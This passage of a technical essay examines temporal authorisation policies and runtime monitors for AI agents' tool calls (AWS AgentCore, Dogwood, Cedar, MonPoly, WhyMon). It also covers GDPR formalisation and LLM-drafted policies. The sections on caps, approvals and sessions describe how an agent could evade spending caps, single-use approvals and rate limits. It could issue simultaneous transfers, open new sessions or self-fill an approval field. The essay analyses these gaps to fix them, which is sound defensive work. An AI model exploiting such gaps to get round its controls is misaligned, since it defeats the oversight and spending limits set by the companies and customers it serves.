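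AWS's walkthrough has this problem. It describes a private banking agent with separate permit policies for a fresh market price, a spending cap and human approval of large trades. The approval policy permits any trade below $25,000, whatever the history. If a company installed these policies together, a $15,000 trade would go through even with a stale price or after the session had reached its cap. The walkthrough says that a request proceeds if all policies permit it, but under Cedar's rules one permit is enough. Writing each requirement as a forbid policy would fix this.

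The walkthrough's cap has another fault. It adds up a cost field in requests for market prices and never counts the trades themselves.

### Three transfers at once

An agent can issue several tool calls without waiting for the first to finish. InfoQ reports an AWS example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 cap. The example gives two versions of the cap that differ by one word, so that one adds up responses and the other adds up requests.

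| | Total at first check | Total at second check | Total at third check | Money transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum of responses | $0 | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| sum of requests | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000, denied | $4,000 |

The engine checks every transfer before any of them has finished, so the sum of responses stays at zero. Twenty simultaneous transfers would also pass, for a total of $40,000.

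The version with responses also lets the agent exceed the cap when it makes its transfers one after another. At the third check, the finished transfers add up to $4,000, which is below the cap, so the engine allows the third transfer and the total reaches $6,000. The engine then denies the fourth. Adding the current amount to the sum of responses would fix the problem for sequential transfers but not for simultaneous ones.

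Counting requests has a smaller drawback. If the bank rejects a transfer that the gateway authorised, the request still counts towards the cap although no money has moved. For a spending limit, overcounting is usually safer than undercounting.

The single-use approval has the same weakness as the sum of responses. If the agent requests two transfers right after one approval, neither has finished when the engine checks the other, so both pass. AWS's walkthrough nevertheless states that each approval covers exactly one execution. A company could give every approval an identifier, require that identifier as an input to the transfer tool, and forbid a transfer if more than one request in the window has the same identifier. However, a failed transfer would also use up its approval.

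### A cool-down that never ends

Using requests everywhere would cause a different problem. AWS's documentation includes a cool-down policy that forbids a transfer if another finished within the last minute. If the policy referred to requests instead of responses, it would be:

□ ∀x. ∀a. (transfer_req(x, a) → ¬◆[0,1] ∃y. ∃b. transfer_req(y, b))

"Once" includes the present, so the current request always makes the right-hand side false. This makes the formula equivalent to "the agent never requests a transfer". The gateway would deny even the first transfer of the session, and waiting a minute wouldn't help, because the next request would also match itself.

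The version with responses works when transfers come one at a time, but two simultaneous transfers would both pass. The documentation's pattern for rate limits can prevent this by counting requests, including the current one, and forbidding the action if the count exceeds a limit. With a limit of one request per minute, the first transfer passes and a simultaneous second one doesn't.

### What the history costs

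According to InfoQ, AWS acknowledges three drawbacks. The engine has to store events, evaluation may take longer as the log grows, and Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work for temporal conditions.

AgentCore limits storage by deleting events after 24 hours. Even so, an agent that makes one successful call per second would accumulate about 172,800 request and response events in a 24-hour session. A monitor such as MonPoly would keep only the facts that can still affect a verdict.

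A company that runs Dogwood outside AgentCore has to build a trustworthy event log itself. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's repository calls for reliable timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage, and a separate history for each customer. It also recommends a policy on how long to keep the log, because tool calls can contain sensitive data.

AWS says the interpreter it released in August is for exploring and testing the language and shouldn't make authorisation decisions in production. AWS has since announced a Dogwood Local Engine for governing agents' actions. It has also introduced Strands Box, which uses Dogwood in sandboxes for agents that read files, run shell commands and execute code.

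The loss of automated analysis is the most serious of the three drawbacks. Automated reasoning can show that a set of Cedar policies permits no possible request, without trying every request. Such checks matter even more for temporal policies, because policies that make sense separately can conflict. One example in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only after a balance lookup, and another permits a balance lookup only after a transfer. If a company used only these two permit policies, the agent could never do either.

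AWS gives this loss as its reason for creating a separate language instead of adding temporal conditions to Cedar. A company can still analyse its stateless policies if it keeps them in plain Cedar. Temporal policies are harder to analyse because first-order temporal logic is undecidable in general. Dogwood's restrictions might make the problem easier, but an analysis tool would have to exploit them.

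In December 2026, AWS introduced a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts policies and uses automated reasoning to look for conflicts. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight deploys approved policies to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box. The article doesn't mention temporal conditions, so it doesn't show whether Greenlight can analyse them.

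### Limits on policies and sessions

As of August 2026, AWS's *Temporal policies* sets these limits:

| What is limited | Limit |
|---|---|
| temporal policies per policy engine | 25 |
| temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| time window | 24 hours |
| history available to a condition | one session |

The walkthrough, also from August, says the basic price covers the first 100 temporal policies per engine, which doesn't fit a limit of 25. The two documents also differ on requests without a session ID. The walkthrough says AgentCore generates a new ID, while the documentation says these requests fail if the engine has a temporal policy.

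The invoice policy just fits within the limits because it needs one "since" and its window is exactly 24 hours. Getting the approval into the right history is harder. AgentCore identifies a session by its ID and the user's identity, so an approval a manager gives under their own login belongs to a different session from the agent's payment. The agent would have to call a tool that asks the manager for approval and returns the answer.

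The policy should then check the tool's output. An example in AWS's documentation requires the approval tool to have returned "true". The walkthrough instead checks an input field, "status", which the caller fills in. If the agent is allowed to call the approval tool, it could write "approved" in that field itself, and only the tool could stop it.

Many of the other rules in the earlier examples don't fit. The bank's authorisation window of 2 to 20 days and the 31-day limit on withdrawals are too long, and the Chinese Wall has no time limit. A deadline for a future receipt doesn't fit either, although InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen.

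Caps are weak because they apply to each session separately. An agent that spends $4,000 in each of ten sessions stays below a $5,000 cap in every one. AWS recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible because each can handle only one authorisation request at a time. However, a cap covers less of the agent's spending when sessions are narrower. Changing a temporal policy also ends all active sessions on its engine, so running totals restart from zero.

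The caller also chooses the session ID. AWS's documentation warns that a rate limit is therefore "not a security control against a determined caller". If the agent's own code can set the ID, the agent can reset the count by starting a new session.

An agent can get around some policies by starting a new session, which has an empty history. A cap or cool-down then allows the action, while a policy that requires an earlier lookup or approval denies it. The company's software should therefore assign session IDs outside the agent's control, and external limits, such as the bank's own on payments, should enforce any total that matters across sessions.

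### Claims and tests

AWS's walkthrough makes too broad a claim when it says that temporal policies "cannot be bypassed regardless of what the agent does". The claim is plausible for the policy engine itself, because the engine runs outside the agent's code. But AWS's own documentation warns about session IDs, and the policies cover only calls that go through the gateway.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, went further when he introduced Greenlight, saying that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Greenlight uses a language model to draft the rules from the company's documents, and such a proof, like VeriMon's, can't show that the rules express what the company meant.

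The tables of permitted and denied requests in AWS's documentation and walkthrough give expected results for invented sequences of calls. Neither those documents nor InfoQ's article on the launch reports how often the policies stop attacks, how often they block legitimate work or how long a check takes. Tests of other enforcers, such as Agent-C and PCAS, support the general approach of blocking calls with a check outside the model, but they don't cover AWS's engine or its policies.

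Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer (*Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I*, 2026) that customers should consider independent assurance. She said that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agent and the security controls, customers still need ways to test whether the controls work.

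AgentCore lets customers collect some of this evidence. In its LOG_ONLY mode, the engine records what each policy would decide without enforcing it, so a company can measure how often policies fire on its own benign tasks before it blocks anything. The TemporalLatency metric records how many milliseconds each temporal evaluation takes, which would show whether checks slow down as a session's history grows. The company would have to stage attacks, including simultaneous calls and changes of session ID, to find out whether the policies stop them.

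## Who writes the formulas, and how are mistakes found?

Even a monitor with a correctness proof, such as VeriMon, applies a wrong formula exactly as written. People may misread the English rule, translate it into a formula incorrectly, or match log entries to the wrong events in the formula.

### What one English rule leaves open

Suppose a company's handbook says that "payments need recent approval". Before anyone can write the formula, the finance department has to answer at least five questions:

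| Question | One answer | Another answer | Case where the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve? | any manager | any manager except the one who requested the payment | a manager approves their own request |
| Which amount does an approval cover? | exactly the approved amount | anything up to it | the agent pays Acme 450 after an approval of 500 |
| How recent must it be? | 24 hours | one working day | a manager approves on Friday and the agent pays on Monday |
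| How many payments does it cover? | any number | one | the agent pays Acme 500 at hour 10 and again at hour 20 |
| What does a revocation cancel? | every approval of that payment | only the revoking manager's own approval | two managers approve 900 for Birch and one of them revokes |

The five questions have two possible answers each, so there are 32 possible policies. The invoice agent's formula uses the first answer to each question, and someone who knows only the handbook could not have predicted that.

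Some answers also need more data in the log. The event approve(p, a) doesn't record the manager, so the second answers to the first and last questions need an extra argument for the manager in that event. MFOTL's time windows are defined in elapsed time, so a rule about working days needs calendar data in the log.

### Turning a law into formulas

Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, examined all 99 articles of the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They looked for duties in which one observable action requires another, and wrote MFOTL formulas for parts of eight articles. Here is how some of the duties turned out:

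| Duty | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|
| give people access to their data on request | whether access followed within 30 days |
| have a legal basis for using data | whether the company claimed one, but not whether it would hold up in court |
| inform people when collecting their data | whether a message went out, but not whether its content was adequate |
| appoint a data protection officer | nothing, because this is not an action of the data system |
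| keep data no longer than necessary | nothing, because the rule has no fixed deadline |

For the right to withdraw consent, the formula has almost the same shape as the invoice policy. Let use(c, d, s) mean that the company uses item d, of data class c, about person s:

□ ∀c. ∀d. ∀s. (use(c, d, s) → (◆ legal_grounds(s, c) ∨ (¬revoke(s, c) S consent(s, c))))

The limit on storage becomes "whenever the company collects data, it eventually deletes the data". This is a liveness property, so no finite log can violate it. The duty to collect only necessary data has the same problem if it is written as "the company eventually uses all the data it collects". That formula is also too strict, because an airline may properly collect an emergency contact, never need it, and delete it after the flight.

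Arfelt and colleagues then checked a real log from a Danish foundation that awards grants. The log contained 12,151 events about 587 applications. None of the entries mentioned consent, so the researchers had to work out which GDPR action each entry represented. For example, applicants could submit the form only after ticking a consent box, so the researchers treated "application received" as a consent event.

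MonPoly found 17 violations. In seven cases, the foundation had an applicant's account number before it approved the grant, and in another it paid out money with no recorded approval. It also never deleted the data of eight applicants who had withdrawn their applications. The last violation was a payment recorded after the case had closed. The log predates the GDPR, so the foundation had not broken the law at the time. The first seven violations depend on the researchers' judgement that the foundation has no legal basis for holding an account number until it approves the grant.

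### Mistakes by experts

The same paper shows how easily experts make mistakes. It gives two formulas for the rule that a company must not use deleted data. One forbids use after a deletion request, and the other forbids use after the deletion. Suppose a customer requests deletion on day 0, and the company uses the data on day 3 and deletes it on day 10. Under the first formula, this use is a violation, although the company had 30 days to respond. The second formula allows it and matches the explanation in the text.

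The formula for the right to object has a less obvious fault:

□ ∀c. ∀d. ∀s. (use(c, d, s) → (¬object(s, c) S legal_grounds(s, c)))

If the company relies on consent alone, it never claims other legal grounds, so the formula flags every use of the data as a violation. On the foundation's log, it would flag every review of an application. Arfelt and colleagues list no such violations, so they may not have run this formula.

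Review by lawyers doesn't necessarily catch such errors. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* describes converting 966 formulas from DAPRECO, an earlier formalisation of the GDPR in another logic, into MFOTL. One of them covers Article 7(1), under which a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person consented. Legal experts had validated the formula, but it applied only if the person consented at the same moment as the company used the data. If someone consented on Monday and the company used the data on Tuesday, the formula didn't require the company to be able to prove consent. Adding "once" before the consent event fixed this.

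According to the paper, the oversight happened because nobody had documented what the events meant and because the original logic represented time in a way that was too complicated even for experts. The paper recommends that a lawyer and a technical expert write each formula together, starting with the meaning of every event. Computer scientists made the paper's own corrections without a lawyer, so those corrections also need a legal check.

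### Translation by language models

Language models can draft policies much faster than people can. Two recent tests used Cedar, the AWS language that Dogwood extends.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had Gemini 3 Pro draft Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and a policy in English. Cedar's tools checked each draft for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules with no effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the draft matched the English.

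The test policy had 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Other researchers had programmed 23 of these by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for such agents, and reported how many their policies would have blocked. They take the high block rates as evidence that their policies cover more of the 88 rules than the handwritten ones do.

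The results don't show that the policies are correct. When the agent tried to change a record, the policies blocked all 99 adversarial runs, but also 253 of the 259 runs on ordinary tasks. A policy that forbade every change would have scored even higher. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. If the recorded runs contain no confirmations, the confirmation rule blocks every change, much as the generic rules did on AgentDojo. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage rather than usefulness, and warn that developers may switch off policies that are too strict.

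In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) worked out what a rule meant before the model wrote the policy. In one example, an album-sharing app has the rule "The producer may also download any track". This could mean that the producer may download tracks without being a band member, or that only a producer who is also a band member may do so. AutoCedar breaks the English into small conditions, and a person or another model approves each one.

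AutoCedar uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the policy must permit and which it must deny. A language model then writes the policy, and Cedar's analysis tool compares it with these limits. If the policy permits too much or too little, the model receives an example of a wrong decision and tries again.

Vatsa and colleagues compared this method with asking the same model, GPT-6-Luna, to write the policy directly:

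| Test | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| policies equivalent to a reference policy | 132 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| correct decisions on requests from three real requirements documents | 109 of 316 | 268 of 316 |

Of the 197 policies AutoCedar completed in the first test, 19, or about one in ten, passed all its checks but still permitted different requests from the reference policy. This happened even though the method was designed to prevent such errors. The English was probably clearer than a typical handbook, because a language model had written it from a complete, structured specification.

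AutoCedar also solved all 221 tasks in a third test, CedarBench. But each task included a formal statement of what the policy must permit and deny, so the test didn't measure whether AutoCedar could work this out from English.

Neither paper tested temporal rules, because plain Cedar policies can't refer to past events. To translate the invoice policy, a model would also have to choose correctly between "once" and "since" and set the right time window. Checking the translation would be harder too. Cedar's tool can determine whether two policies permit the same requests, but no algorithm can always determine whether two first-order temporal formulas are equivalent.

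### Reading the reason for a verdict

MonPoly's report for hour 35 is just the pair (Birch, 900). WhyMon, the monitor by Lima and colleagues, adds a proof tree, which justifies the verdict on a formula by the verdicts on its parts. Here is the tree for this violation, with the numbers referring to time-points:

```
violated at 6: pay(Birch, 900) → (¬revoke(Birch, 900) S[0,24] approve(Birch, 900))
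├─ satisfied at 6: pay(Birch, 900)
└─ violated at 6: ¬revoke(Birch, 900) S[0,24] approve(Birch, 900)
   ├─ violated at 5: ¬revoke(Birch, 900)
   │  └─ satisfied at 5: revoke(Birch, 900)
   └─ violated at 5 and 6: approve(Birch, 900)
```

The "since" is false because of the revocation and the lack of a new approval, which are the two branches under it. The approval at time-point 3 doesn't appear in the tree because the revocation cancels it.

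The payment to Acme at hour 30 has a different tree. Its "since" is false because no approval of 500 for Acme appears at time-points 2, 3 or 4, the only time-points in the window. From the two trees, the finance department can tell that one approval was revoked and the other had expired, and that the payments need different follow-up.

WhyMon also explains why a formula is satisfied, which helps people find violations that a wrong formula misses. If somebody had written "once" instead of "since", WhyMon would accept the payment to Birch and give the approval at time-point 3 as the reason. A manager who remembers that the approval was revoked would notice the mistake, but with MonPoly they would have no report to examine.

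Users explore the trees in a table with a column for each part of the formula. A separate program, proved correct in Isabelle, can check each tree against the trace, so users don't have to trust WhyMon's own code. Lima and colleagues demonstrate the explanations on three examples but don't test whether the explanations help people find mistakes.

### Test traces and trial runs

People who can't read a formula can still say whether a particular payment should go through. The last column of the table of questions gives five such cases. The policy's author can turn each into a short trace, ask the finance department for the right verdict, and compare it with the monitor's. Payments 24 and 25 hours after an approval would test the edge of the window.

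A program can also find useful test cases by comparing two candidate formulas. It can generate random traces, run both formulas on each, and show the author the shortest trace on which they give different results. An approval followed by a revocation and a payment is enough to distinguish "once" from "since". The author doesn't have to think of revocations in advance, but the program can only find differences between the formulas it is given, so if both ignore repeated payments, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

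A trial run, for example in AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode, uses real activity instead. People then examine what the monitor would have blocked. A trial of the medical policies would quickly have shown that they block almost every change to a record.

Trial runs are better at finding false alarms than missed violations, because a missed violation produces no report. To find missed violations, somebody also has to examine a sample of the accepted actions. A trial also can't show how the agent would react to a refusal.

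### Changing a policy while the monitor is running

Once someone finds a mistake, the company has to replace the formula, often in the middle of a trace. The old monitor has stored only what the old formula needed. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) studies when a monitor can switch to a new policy using only its stored state. The results cover past-time rules without variables, and monitors that keep a separate state for each part of the formula, as MonPoly and DejaVu do.

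In one example, a public registry must notify users within 30 days of processing their data, and a new law shortens the deadline to 15 days. The monitor already stores how long ago the earliest action without a notification occurred, so it can apply the new deadline at once.

Another change, to a rule that each notification must follow the previous one within 30 days, fails. Suppose the registry has processed no data. The old monitor then has the same state whether or not the registry sent a notification on day 0, because the old rule doesn't need this information. By day 31, the new rule is violated in one case and satisfied in the other, and the monitor can't distinguish them.

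Whether a monitor can continue after a rule changes also depends on how the old formula was written. "A manager approved at some time, or a director approved at some time" means the same as "a manager or a director approved at some time". But a monitor for the first version stores separately whether a manager approved and whether a director did, while a monitor for the second stores only whether either of them did. If the company later accepts only directors' approvals, the first monitor can continue and the second can't.

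The same reasoning applies to the invoice policy:

| Change | What the old table lacks | Possible errors in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| window cut from 24 to 12 hours | nothing | none |
| window extended from 24 to 48 hours | approvals more than 24 hours old | false alarms |
| "once" replaced by "since" | earlier revocations | missed violations |
| approvals made single-use | earlier payments | missed violations |

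Suppose the company notices at hour 34 that it wrote "once" instead of "since". The old table still contains the approval for Birch, and the old monitor never stored the revocation at hour 33. If the new monitor reuses this table, it accepts the payment at hour 35, which is the violation the correction was meant to catch.

Hublet and colleagues prove that, for the rules they study, an algorithm can always determine whether a change is possible. The problem is PSPACE-complete for past-time LTL and EXPSPACE-complete for past-time MTL with whole-number timestamps. With real-valued timestamps, the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed-height tower of exponentials. For rules with variables, they cite an earlier algorithm for MonPoly that handles only some pairs of policies.

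A company can avoid the problem by keeping enough of the log to run the new monitor on past events first. The invoice policy needs only the last 24 hours of the log, or 48 if the company extends the window, but the Chinese Wall policy needs all of it. In AgentCore, changing a temporal policy ends all active sessions, so an agent that got an approval a minute earlier has to ask for it again.
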